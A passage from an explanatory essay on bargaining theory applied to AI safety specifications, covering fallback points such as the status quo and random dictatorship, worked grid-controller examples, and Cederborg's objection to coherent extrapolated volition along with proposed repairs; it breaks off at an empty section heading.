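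Without a baseline of this kind, the specification would hold the controller responsible for blackouts from storms that no controller could withstand, and it might be impossible to prove that the controller meets a strict cap. But the baseline can also be harsh on the AI system. In the original 10,000 years, the controller prevents 15 blackouts and causes 5, and the specification counts only the 5.

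"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. If human staff would take over when the controller is idle, many of the controller's blackouts will count toward the cap. If nobody would balance the grid, hardly any will count, because the grid would collapse almost at once anyway. Whoever writes this part of the world model can loosen or tighten the cap without changing the agreed number, so the parties should negotiate the baseline and its date along with the cap.

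### Power for whoever likes the default

The main objection to using the status quo as the fallback is that it gives the most power to whoever is most content with it. In the examples so far, this has mostly helped the residents, but it can also let a company get a looser specification by deploying before it negotiates. Suppose the operator has already installed an AI controller without a cap, and this is worth 0.8 to the operator and 0.1 to the residents. The Nash solution is then x = 0.27, a cap of about 1 in 340, which permits five times the blackout risk that the parties would accept if the old control room were the fallback.

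Fewer deals are also possible when the parties are content with the status quo. If the old control room were worth 0.5 to the operator and 0.9 to the residents, both would accept only an x between 0.68 and 0.71. If it were instead worth 0.55 to the operator, no cap would suit both.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, encountered both effects when it built its moral parliament tool, which models decisions by people who are unsure which moral view is right. Users choose worldviews, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, and give each one delegates in proportion to their confidence in it. The delegates then divide a budget among hypothetical charitable projects.

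Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* documents a tool that includes Nash bargaining among its methods, and it discusses several fallbacks for it. Failed talks could leave the person paralysed, so that no worldview gets anything, or let the most trusted worldview decide alone. If bargaining fails, the tool by default lets each worldview spend its own share of the budget as it likes.

With this fallback, according to the documentation, "bargains happen somewhat rarely". Suppose two worldviews control $100 each and have different favourite projects. If they pool their money, a compromise project gets $200 instead of each favourite getting $100. A worldview that values only its own favourite and the compromise gains from this only if a dollar spent on the compromise does more than half as much good as a dollar spent on the favourite. If each extra dollar does less good than the last, the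 compromise has to be even better.

Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, using a 2019 survey of its members' moral views. Nash bargaining gave results very similar to those from letting each worldview spend its share.

Deals are easier when the fallback is bad for everyone. If one worldview would fund gun rights and another gun control, their spending might cancel out, and both could prefer to give to Oxfam even if neither likes it much. A fallback worth nothing to anyone would encourage many more compromises, but some worldviews would get less than they could by spending their own share of the money.

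In *All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Derek Shiller writes that the results of the tool's Nash bargaining are very sensitive to the default: "Anyone who is happy with defaults gets disproportionate bargaining power." He was responding to *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), which calls for advanced AI to reflect everyone's values. Shiller doubts that any default is neutral. If it is "no future at all", for instance, people who think it wrong to create new lives will have little reason to bargain. John replied that he cares more about Nash's way of weighing preferences than about the rest of the set-up, but accepted that without the fallback it would no longer be rational for everyone to take part.

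The tool is weak evidence about how often real parties would reach a deal on safety. Its projects are hypothetical, and its budget can be split, so each worldview can fund its favourite without the others, whereas a grid has one blackout cap for everybody. The documentation also quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argue that there may be no fact about what moral theories would do without an agreement, so a modeller can choose whichever default gives sensible results. But the operator and the residents will face real consequences if they fail to agree, and they can't choose these for convenience.

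### Hold-outs

A party can also pretend to be content with the default to get a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock argue that this gets worse as the number of parties grows. When two people bargain, either can block the whole gain, but whoever does so also loses their own share and is plainly responsible. With three, each can still block the whole gain but is less responsible for the outcome and less sure that a concession will secure a deal. They expect bargaining costs to rise with every added party, probably at an increasing rate. They base this on incentives and everyday experience of committees, not on measurements.

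If each party independently has a 2% chance of holding out until the talks collapse, two parties would reach a deal 96% of the time, but fifty parties would reach one only 36% of the time.

Sincere refusals can obstruct agreement just as much. Suppose one district has the same payoffs as the other residents but owns backup generators, so the status quo is worth 0.95 to it. It would refuse any x below 0.78, and the loosest cap that everyone could accept would tighten from about 1 in 540 to about 1 in 3,600. The other parties can't easily tell whether the district's refusal is sincere.

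One reply is that the operator could compensate the district. At x = 0.62 the district falls about 0.09 short of its status quo, while the operator gains 0.42. If both measure their payoffs in the same money, the operator can cover the district's loss and still gain. But once it pays one district, others have a reason to claim that they are also content with the status quo, and five such payments would cost more than the operator's gain.

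Buchanan and Tullock's own reply is to require less than unanimity. A stubborn member of a possible majority then has little power, because someone else can take their place. If 45 of the fifty parties were enough, a 2% chance of each party holding out would block fewer than one deal in a thousand. They think a rational person would choose the rule with the lowest sum of bargaining costs and costs imposed on dissenters. According to Econlib's account of their theory, this person would want a rule closer to unanimity for decisions likely to affect existing property rights.

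The argument assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, and that they expect to be on different sides at different times. These assumptions are less plausible for a safety specification. People who depend on the weakest part of the grid know they will bear the blackout risk every year, and they have little reason to expect that being outvoted now will benefit them later.

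An expiry date on the default would put pressure on hold-outs without taking away anyone's veto. For example, a law could close the old control room in a year and ration electricity until the parties agree. If the operator and the residents both valued rationing at 0, the Nash solution would move from x = 0.62 to 0.50, and the cap would loosen from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 1,000. The deadline would make delay worse for the district with generators, but it would also remove the safe alternative that had let the other residents insist on a tighter cap. A different penalty, such as a fine on the operator, would tighten the cap.

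## A random dictator as the fallback point

Using the status quo as the fallback gives an advantage to whoever is comfortable with it. A lottery could replace it. Each party names the specification it would choose alone. If talks fail, a regulator draws one party's name and imposes that party's choice. The lottery's expected payoffs are the fallback point from which the parties bargain.

In the grid example, the random dictator is a coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1, which gives a fallback of (0.5, 0.5) and an agreement at x = 0.5. The toss happens only if the talks fail, and it sets the cap at either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average permitted risk is then about 1 in 200 a year, five times what the agreement would have allowed.

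### Gibbard's ballots in a hat

The lottery comes from the study of voting, where it is called random dictatorship. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which voting methods, including those that use chance, never reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. One such method is to draw one ballot at random and adopt the option ranked first on it. Misreporting can't help a voter, because their ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then they want their true favourite at the top.

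Gibbard calls choosing a dictator at random unattractive, but he proves that any method in which no one can gain by lying about their preferences must work this way, though people's chances of being dictator may be unequal. The proof assumes that there are at least three options and that no option can win if everyone ranks the same other option above it.

He also proves that such a lottery can be wasteful. If one voter has a 50% chance of getting their favourite option, and a compromise is worth more than half as much to each voter as their own favourite, everyone would prefer the compromise to the lottery. The cap of 1 in 1,000 is a compromise of this kind. This waste is a serious defect in a method for making the final decision, but it is useful in a fallback because it gives the parties a reason to agree.

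Gibbard's guarantee against lying covers final decisions and doesn't extend to fallbacks. Suppose the operator could also run its controller with no cap, which would be worth 0.95 to the operator and −1 to the residents. The operator prefers x = 0, but if it names "no cap" instead, the fallback becomes (0.475, 0). The Nash solution then moves from x = 0.5 to x = 0.38, and the operator's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

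### Moral theories as bargainers

The random-dictator lottery became a possible fallback in work on moral uncertainty. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a person's moral theories bargaining over what the person should do, with each theory weighted by the person's confidence in it. They write that "it is unclear how the disagreement point should be identified".

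They suggest several candidates, including the worst payoff available to each theory and an outside option such as doing nothing. Another is the "random dictator point", a lottery in which each theory's favourite act has a probability equal to the person's confidence in that theory. They adopt none of these and try to reach conclusions that don't depend on the choice. Greaves does choose the lottery in her slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, where each act's probability is "the agent's credence that that (pure) act is best".

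The slides also show a limit of this fallback. If someone is 90% confident that eating meat is fine and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong, and can only eat it or refrain, then under the model they should eat meat with 90% probability. Any other probability would be worse for one of the theories, so bargaining can't change the result. Similarly, if engineers on the grid could certify only x = 0 and x = 1, bargaining would leave them with the coin toss they started from.

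Bargaining parties do better when they have more options and when they settle several questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to prevent human extinction or to help local homeless people. One theory gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If a coin toss settles each question separately, each theory's expected payoff is 0. If the theories settle both questions together, each concedes the question it gives less weight, and both get 9 out of a possible 10. Parties who negotiate a safety specification clause by clause could miss similar trades.

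Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the formula with the kind of moral parliament that Rethink Priorities' tool models. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord don't name a fallback point, but if the delegates made no deals, each would vote for their favourite option and the result would be a random dictatorship. They avoid that label because it "strongly implies that one voter gets their way entirely", whereas their delegates may vote for a compromise.

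They like the lottery because every vote changes the odds, so "all parties have an incentive to bargain with even small minorities". But they don't want an option that almost everyone dislikes to win by luck, so they suggest that the delegates negotiate as if the lottery were real, while the option with the most votes actually wins. They concede that delegates in a real parliament would notice the trick. The operator and the residents would notice it too, so their lottery would have to be real.

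Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, discusses giving each theory a share of the person's resources instead of a chance to decide everything. This is much like the default in Rethink Priorities' tool. But a blackout cap can't be divided this way.

All these versions assume that each party has a single favourite. Suppose a data centre joins the talks, with one ticket in the draw, and is equally happy with any cap of 1 in 1,000 or stricter. The operator's fallback is then 0.58 if the data centre names x = 0.5 and 0.33 if it names x = 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set this problem aside. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of handling ties preserves both efficiency and immunity to lying, even if immunity to lying is required only in a much weaker form.

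### When the chosen party must respect the others

The lottery described so far lets the winner impose anything. In Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, the winner may demand only what the others would accept rather than have no agreement. For example, a seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her and $10 to the only buyer. If she wins the draw, she charges $10, and if the buyer wins, he pays nothing. Each expects to gain $5.

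On the grid, the two versions differ when they start from the status quo. The old control room is worth 0.6 to the residents, so the unconstrained lottery, at 0.5, would leave them worse off. In the conditional version, the winner must choose from the range both accept, so the operator picks x = 0.37 and the residents x = 0.89. The draw is worth 0.53 to the operator and 0.79 to the residents, and both prefer it to the old control room.

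The conditional lottery, unlike the unconstrained one, therefore needs another fallback to define what the other parties would accept. If that fallback is the status quo, the party most content with it keeps its advantage.

The winner's demand can also reveal private information. In another of Salamanca's examples, the seller knows whether her object is good, and worth $10 to the buyer, or poor, and worth $5. The buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is good, so he would pay up to $7 if he learned nothing from her demand. But a seller with a good object could do better with a different offer. If the buyer therefore concludes that only a seller with a poor object would ask for $7, he refuses. Residents might similarly look for clues about the condition of the old control room in the operator's demand.

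### Midpoint domination

The conditional lottery gives a test for bargaining rules. A rule passes if each of n parties gains at least 1/n of the most it could gain while the others stay at or above the fallback. Joel Sobel introduced this condition, called midpoint domination, in 1981, and Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies both it and Nash's condition about removing unchosen options.

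To prove that the Nash solution passes, suppose that some deal would benefit everyone. Let gᵢ be party i's gain over the fallback at a feasible outcome, gᵢ* its gain at the Nash solution, and Mᵢ its largest possible gain when nobody falls below the fallback. We will show that gᵢ* ≥ Mᵢ/n.

The first step is to show that every feasible outcome satisfies

g₁/g₁* + g₂/g₂* + … + gₙ/gₙ* ≤ n

If some outcome broke this limit, the parties could choose it with a tiny probability ε and the Nash solution otherwise. Party i's gain would then change by the fraction ε(gᵢ/gᵢ* − 1). For small ε, the product of the gains changes by roughly the sum of these fractions, which is ε times the amount by which the sum of the ratios gᵢ/gᵢ* exceeds n. The product would therefore rise, but the Nash solution already maximises it, so no such outcome exists. With two parties, the outcomes that exactly meet the limit form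 a straight line, called a supporting line, that touches the frontier at the Nash solution.

At the outcome that gives party i its largest gain, Mᵢ, no party is below the fallback, so none of the other ratios is negative. The ratio Mᵢ/gᵢ* is therefore no larger than the whole sum, which is at most n, so gᵢ* ≥ Mᵢ/n.

With the status quo as the fallback, the operator could gain at most 0.66 and the residents 0.39. The Nash solution gives them 0.42 and 0.26, more than half of each party's maximum. With two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also always gives each at least half of its maximum. The equal-gains solution falls short here because it gives the operator 0.31, just under half of 0.66.

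Salamanca uses the same geometry to repair the lottery when it is wasteful. Suppose the seller must pay a 60% tax on income above $5. She keeps only $7 if she charges $10, so the draw is worth $3.50 to her and $5 to the buyer, although a price of $5 would give each of them $5. Salamanca extends the frontier to the straight line it would follow without the tax, where the draw is worth $5 to each. That outcome was already possible with the tax, so by Nash's condition, removing the extra options should not change the answer.

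The proof fails for the unconstrained lottery because a winner who can push the others below the fallback makes some of the ratios negative. Party i's ratio can then exceed n even though the sum stays within the limit. This happens when the operator has already installed an uncapped controller worth 0.8 to it and 0.1 to the residents. The Nash solution gives the residents 0.46, but an unconstrained draw between x = 0 and x = 1 would give them 0.5 on average, so they would prefer the draw, which could leave the operator with nothing.

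With three or more parties, even the conditional lottery can give one party more than the Nash solution does. In the earlier three-party talks, a hospital with payoff x and a fallback of 0 joined the operator and the residents. The hospital and the residents would both choose x = 0.89 if they won, so the draw is worth 0.72 to the hospital, compared with 0.67 under the three-party Nash solution. The draw is better for the hospital because it also benefits when the residents win. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees the hospital only a third of its largest gain, or 0.30.

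### Raiffa's repeated lottery

In the 1950s, Howard Raiffa proposed a procedure that repeats the conditional lottery. The expected payoffs of each draw become the fallback for the next, in which the winner must leave the other party at least its fallback payoff. The grid example goes as follows, starting from (0, 0).

| Draw | Cap if the operator wins | Cap if the residents win | Expected payoffs |
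|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | about 1 in 390 | about 1 in 2,600 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | about 1 in 830 | about 1 in 1,200 | (0.748, 0.748) |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | (0.75, 0.75) |

In the second draw, for example, the operator must leave the residents at least 0.5. The loosest specification that does so is x = 0.29, which is worth 0.91 to the operator. The residents' best choice, x = 0.71, is worth 0.91 to them and 0.5 to the operator. Each side's average over the two choices is 0.71.

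The sequence ends at the Nash solution here because the example is symmetric. Starting from the status quo, it ends at x = 0.614, between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 0.612 and the Nash solution of 0.620.

The procedure also makes a failed negotiation less dangerous. If the rules specified the second draw as the fallback, the loosest limit the operator could impose would be 1 in 390. The average permitted risk after a breakdown would fall from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 670, and the parties could still gain from a deal.

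### What the lottery ignores

The unconstrained lottery's main attraction is that it ignores what the parties hold today. With the status quo as the fallback, an operator that deploys an uncapped controller before negotiating can get the cap loosened to about 1 in 340. With the lottery as the fallback, deploying first doesn't change anyone's favourite specification, so the cap stays at 1 in 1,000.

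The lottery also gives the parties equal chances without comparing their payoffs, because rescaling a party's payoffs changes neither its favourite specification nor its chance of being picked.

Options that nobody would choose have no effect either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a grant-maker who receives four applications, one of them for a cruel and nearly useless experiment on rats. They argue that this application shouldn't influence the choice among the other three. It doesn't when the lottery is the fallback, because no theory ranks it first. If the fallback were each theory's worst available payoff, the experiment would lower the fallback from 10 to −50 for a theory that gives weight to animal welfare.

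Options that one party strongly favours affect the agreement even if the others would never accept them. Suppose a law bans caps looser than about 1 in 320. The operator's best remaining option is then x = 0.25, so the fallback becomes (0.47, 0.72). The Nash solution tightens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600, even though the parties weren't going to choose any of the banned caps. Whoever decides which specifications a winner may impose therefore influences the final cap. This matters even more if a party wants others harmed, because its favourite specification might hurt them.

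Someone must also be able to enforce the draw. If the old control room were worth 0.8 to the residents, they would rather keep it than accept the draw, worth 0.5, or the deal, worth 0.75. Unless a law closed the control room or bound the residents to the result, they could refuse to take part, and the status quo would remain the fallback.

### Who holds the tickets

Equal chances require a decision about who gets a ticket. Suppose the residents hold a share p of the tickets and the operator holds the rest. The draw is then worth 1 − p to the operator and p to the residents, and the Nash condition simplifies to

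3x² − 2x³ = p

| Tickets | Residents' share | Nash x | Blackout cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each party | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two of three for the residents | 2/3 | 0.61 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| One for the operator and one for each of 500 households | 500/501 | 0.97 | about 1 in 8,900 |

The table treats the residents as one party no matter how many tickets they hold. If they negotiated as two identical groups with one ticket each, their gain would enter the Nash product twice, and x would rise from 0.61 to 0.67. The operator would therefore want them to negotiate as one party.

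Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by using each theory's share as its bargaining weight, the exponent on its gain in the Nash product. Splitting a theory into two copies then makes no difference. If the residents' share sets both their bargaining weight and their chance in the draw, as in Greaves's slides, the grid's solution is exactly x = p. If the residents hold two of the three tickets, x is 0.67 and the cap is about 1 in 2,200.

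In moral uncertainty, a person's confidence in each theory determines that theory's chance of being chosen. A safety negotiation has no equivalent way to set each party's chance. Giving each organisation one lottery ticket favours the operator, while giving each household one favours the residents. Allocating tickets in proportion to exposure to blackouts would require the parties to agree first on how to measure exposure.

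### A bargaining game without a lottery

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) presents a two-party negotiation that needs neither a lottery nor a fallback point. The first party proposes a set of options. The second party either picks one or replies with its own set, at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

Suppose the operator proposes every x from 0 to 0.4. The residents can reply with every x from 0.6 to 1, and the operator's best choice is 0.6. If the operator proposes every x from 0 to 0.5, the residents can do no better than 0.5. The greedier proposal therefore leaves the operator worse off, and the cap settles at 1 in 1,000.

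Echenique and Núñez score an outcome for each party by the share of options that the party likes no better than that outcome. They prove that, under mild conditions, the game gives each party a score of at least one half. An option picked at random from all of them also scores one half on average, so the guarantee resembles a lottery over specifications in which no party is dictator.

The guarantee depends on how the parties measure the size of a set. The example measures it in units of x. If they measured it by the blackout probability, the game would settle at the midpoint between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which is about 1 in 200. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make the compromise any efficient outcome that is neither party's favourite.

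## Random dictatorship when some parties want others harmed

In the grid example, the operator and the residents disagree about a cap, but neither wants the other to suffer. A random-dictator fallback is much more dangerous when one party values harm to others for its own sake, because that party might win the draw. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals an advanced AI should have, found this problem in a proposal for an AI far more powerful than a grid controller.

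### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, gives an example of extrapolation. A friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it if they had known. "Coherent" means the AI acts only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would stop another AI from killing everyone, but it wouldn't choose people's pizza toppings.

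People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict, and Yudkowsky's suggestion for such cases came from work on moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord date the idea of a moral parliament to Nick Bostrom in 2006. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009) briefly sketched the idea, based on joint work with Ord. The sketch already included the pretend lottery, in which delegates bargain as if chance will decide, although the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom wanted the lottery to stop a bare majority from having all the power.

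Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital entry applied the model to CEV, with delegates representing living people instead of moral theories. He thought it would protect minorities with strong convictions. A small group that cared intensely about animals could use its influence to prevent cruelty, and would probably succeed because few others would gain much from the cruelty. These delegates also assume that the fallback is a random dictatorship.

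### Cederborg's objection

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023), everyone has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and the delegates hold a single vote on which AI to build. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The fanatics' delegates think that every vote for the maximum punishment makes it more likely, so they will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
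2. They would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
3. The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery. They would accept the lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of something far worse.
4. Most delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific. All the argument needs is that a clever AI could devise something much worse.

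Suppose there are ten parties and a world without the AI is worth 0 to each. Nine parties have the same favourite outcome, which is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to the tenth. The tenth party's favourite is worth 1 to itself and −100 to each of the others. The nine would therefore rather have no AI than accept more than a 1 in 101 risk of the tenth party's favourite, even if they otherwise got their own.

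If each party has one ticket, the lottery is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1 to each of the nine and 0.1 to the tenth. Each of the nine therefore counts any deal worth more than −9.1 as a gain.

If a lesser harm is also possible, worth −8 to each of the nine and 0.5 to the tenth, all ten prefer it to the lottery. They can also agree to impose it with probability t and otherwise choose the nine's favourite, which is worth 1 − 9t to each of the nine and 0.5t to the tenth. The tenth refuses any t below 0.2, so the nine can't get more than −0.8, which is worse for them than having no AI.

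| Bargaining rule | Chance of the lesser harm | Payoff to each of the nine | Payoff to the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 29% | −1.63 | 0.15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 63% | −4.69 | 0.32 |
| Equal gains | 99%, and otherwise the worst harm | −8.70 | 0.50 |

The nine do best under the Nash solution because each of their gains is a separate factor in the product. This protection weakens as the threatened harm grows. If the tenth party's favourite outcome were worth −1,000 to the nine, the lottery would be worth −99.1 to them, and the Nash solution would select the lesser harm with certainty. The tenth party would then get 0.50 instead of 0.15, with the same preferences, because its favourite outcome hurts the others more.

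In Bostrom's version, the nine don't need to make these concessions. Without a deal, their preferred option would win the real vote by nine to one, but their delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome. Telling them the truth would remove the threat, but Cederborg points out that any majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital entry, agreeing with Cederborg and calling the problem "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He argued that if 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can "steal the entire future".

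With his figures, the lottery would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would rather give the 1% everything than face the draw. That is the most the 1% could demand, and a bargaining rule might give them much less. Suppose one of 100 parties is hostile and values control of all resources, used harmlessly, half as much as it values hell for the others. The Nash solution gives it about 3% of the resources, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about half.

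Cederborg says that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade, and takes this as evidence that such proposals are hard to check. The parliament was over a decade old by 2023, but Yudkowsky applied it to CEV only in 2016. Bostrom originally used it for one person's moral theories, which are seldom aimed at harming one another, so that use is less exposed to the problem.

Yudkowsky never meant CEV to be the goal of the first advanced AI. But, as Cederborg (2025) notes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, the usual plan is to build a limited AI first and a CEV system later, so a flaw in CEV would still matter.

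### Would the nine really give in?

A commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post compared the argument to a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the two punishments might be almost equally bad, and the heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser one.

Such a limit restricts what the fanatics can extract. If nothing can be worse than −100, the nine will refuse any deal worth less than −9.1. But they will still accept the harm worth −8, so the limit reduces the problem but does not remove it.

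Cederborg agrees that the heretics would refuse a lesser punishment that was almost as bad as the maximum. But he expects that a clever AI could devise something far worse than any person could imagine, and he doesn't consider a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 small enough to count as a Pascal's mugging.

He also described milder cases. In one, half of the heretics would convert to avoid punishment, so they vote with the fanatics to punish the rest. In another, a man called Steve wants everyone else to suffer but will settle for extra resources, and the more harm he wants to do, the more he receives. Both cases can arise without extreme payoffs if a party would rather hurt others than leave them alone.

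### Allowing only improvements on a world without the AI

To fix this, Dalrymple, writing online as "davidad", proposed that the random dictator choose only among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence. This is Salamanca's conditional lottery with the world without the AI as its starting point, and it has the general appeal of a status-quo fallback.

In the ten-party example, the tenth party, if drawn, could then impose the lesser harm with a probability of at most 11%, at which point the other nine have an expected payoff of 0. The whole lottery is worth 0.9 to each of the nine, compared with −9.1 before.

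Cederborg replied that there may be no outcome that every party accepts. A fanatic may think an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is so unethical that the world would be better without it. Suppose the nine's favourite outcome is worth −0.2 to the tenth party instead of 0. The tenth now insists on at least a 29% chance of the lesser harm, but the nine still accept at most 11%, so the AI can do nothing. One fanatic and one unwilling victim can cause this, even among billions of people.

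Another commenter doubted that such a fanatic would refuse every bargain. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can share twenty cakes, and the fanatic loses one unit of payoff for each cake a heretic gets. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Everyone is better off, although the split is unfair.

Cederborg's argument therefore depends on there being someone whom no amount of cake would satisfy. In the ten-party example, a deal is possible if the tenth party dislikes the nine's favourite by less than about 0.06. Cederborg thinks that among billions of people, at least one will have a conviction they wouldn't give up for anything others could offer. This seems likely, and such a person need not be hostile. Cederborg imagines two people who each want an AI to rebuild a different ancient Egyptian temple, where the two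 temples come from different periods but used the same stones. If each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the wrong temple, no outcome is acceptable to both.

The commenter put the chance that no acceptable outcome exists at 20%, and gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely:

- **Extrapolation (20%).** The fanatic's beliefs might not survive it.
- **Options the fanatic could accept (50%).** For example, the delegates could create an AI that is unable to punish heretics and so has no duty to, or many human-level AIs that don't decide the fate of the world.
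- **An ingenious solution (80%).** Delegates who know everything and have thought for an eternity might find one that nobody has considered.

If these were independent, the probability that all three fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%. The commenter's 20% makes sense if they tend to fail together, which is plausible because one person who is stubborn enough could defeat all three. The commenter also warned that the figures were neither stable nor precise.

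Cederborg answered that the fanatic would see building an AI that can't punish as avoiding the duty to punish, and creating many smaller AIs as deciding the fate of the world. He also argued that delegates can't use ingenuity to find an acceptable outcome if the rules start them with an empty list. If delegates could add to the list, the fanatics' delegates could add punishments.

The commenter eventually accepted that the constraint, as Dalrymple had stated it, would leave the AI with nothing it could do. The commenter then proposed comparing each outcome with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing, so that the fanatic could no longer object to its existence. Cederborg replied that another fanatic might tolerate an idle AI but object as soon as it acted without punishing anyone. The commenter found this second fanatic less convincing and thought the new baseline was better,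 though not a full solution.

### Whether reflection would remove the hostility

CEV counts only the wishes people would have after learning more and reflecting, so it might remove the fanatics' wishes before any bargaining starts. In Arbital's example, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

This could work for hostility that rests on a mistake. People who wanted to punish heretics because they thought heresy caused plagues would presumably change their minds. But Cederborg's fanatic thinks punishment is a duty, and new facts might not change that. The commenter replied that "heresy" may mean nothing to someone who knows the truth about the universe, and that people with such beliefs already put up with a world in which heretics go unpunished. Cederborg sees a difference, because a superintelligent AI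 could punish heretics and would choose not to.

Neither side has evidence about extrapolated people, since no one has been extrapolated. The commenter cited a survey in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. This suggests that spite is common, but it isn't evidence about whether spite would survive reflection.

The share of fanatics that extrapolation would have to convert depends on the repair. If a share p of the parties is hostile, the plain lottery is worth 1 − 101p to everyone else, which is −9.1 for a share of 10%, −0.01 for 1% and 0.90 for 0.1%. Converting 99 of every 100 fanatics would therefore nearly solve the problem. Under Dalrymple's constraint, extrapolation would have to convert every fanatic who can't be bought off.

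The designers could also choose an extrapolation method because it makes fanatics harmless. Cederborg opposes this because he thinks it would rewrite people's values in ways they would find horrific and could have unforeseen side effects.

### Leaving hostile preferences out

If reflection can't remove hostile preferences, the rules could ignore them. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count when a society adds up its members' preferences, though a sadist's other interests should still count as much as anyone's. Under this rule, the tenth party would have no reason to choose the harmful outcome if it won the draw.

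The commenter suggested that CEV similarly ignore any wish for another person to be worse off. Cederborg objected that fanatics can want the same treatment of heretics for other reasons. A fanatic might want heretics to live in a particular way that happens to be terrible for them, without caring whether they suffer. A list of forbidden motives would probably miss some of these cases.

Under Cederborg's own rule, the AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expressed concern for his wellbeing or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics with punishment, since the heretics wouldn't approve. Cederborg calls this kind of influence over preferences about oneself necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

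It isn't always clear whom a preference is about. A factory owner who wants cheap production may be indifferent to the people downstream, but the waste poisons them anyway. Cederborg's rule would block a preference for poisoning those people, but it might not block the owner's preference for cheap production.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy avoids judging motives by splitting the world into what each party experiences and everything else. Let xᵢ be party i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ everyone else's, and y the parts of the world that nobody observes. Kosoy replaces party i's payoff uᵢ with

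Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the largest value of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

Each party is thus treated as if everyone else were already living exactly as it would like. Kosoy calls this "denosing", because it removes people's reasons to be nosy. The parties bargain twice. The first round uses the denosed payoffs, with extinction as the fallback. The second uses their real payoffs, with the outcome of the first round as the fallback.

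In the ten-party example, the tenth party cares only about what happens to the other nine, so it is indifferent between all outcomes in the first round and the nine get their favourite. That outcome, worth 1 to each of the nine and 0 to the tenth, becomes the fallback for the second round. The tenth can then get a harmful outcome only if the nine agree, which they won't, so they keep their payoff of 1.

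Another participant in that discussion asked about a sadist who wants to experience a perfect simulation of a victim's suffering. The simulated victim would be part of the sadist's own experiences, which denosing does not affect. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more advanced theory could rule this out, but had not worked out how.

### Limiting what the winner can do

The rules could instead list actions that no winner may take against anyone, whatever the reason. If the list forbade the outcome worth −100, the worst the tenth party could do would be the harm worth −8. The lottery would then be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 to each of the nine, which is slightly better than having no AI.

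A single fanatic can't block every outcome under this rule, because the limits don't depend on what anyone prefers. But someone has to list the limits, and an advanced AI could find terrible outcomes that they never thought of. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even minimal rights over one's own life can rule out outcomes that everyone would prefer, if people care about how others live. Cederborg's rule reduces this problem, since people can consent to preferences about themselves.

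### A hostile party on the grid

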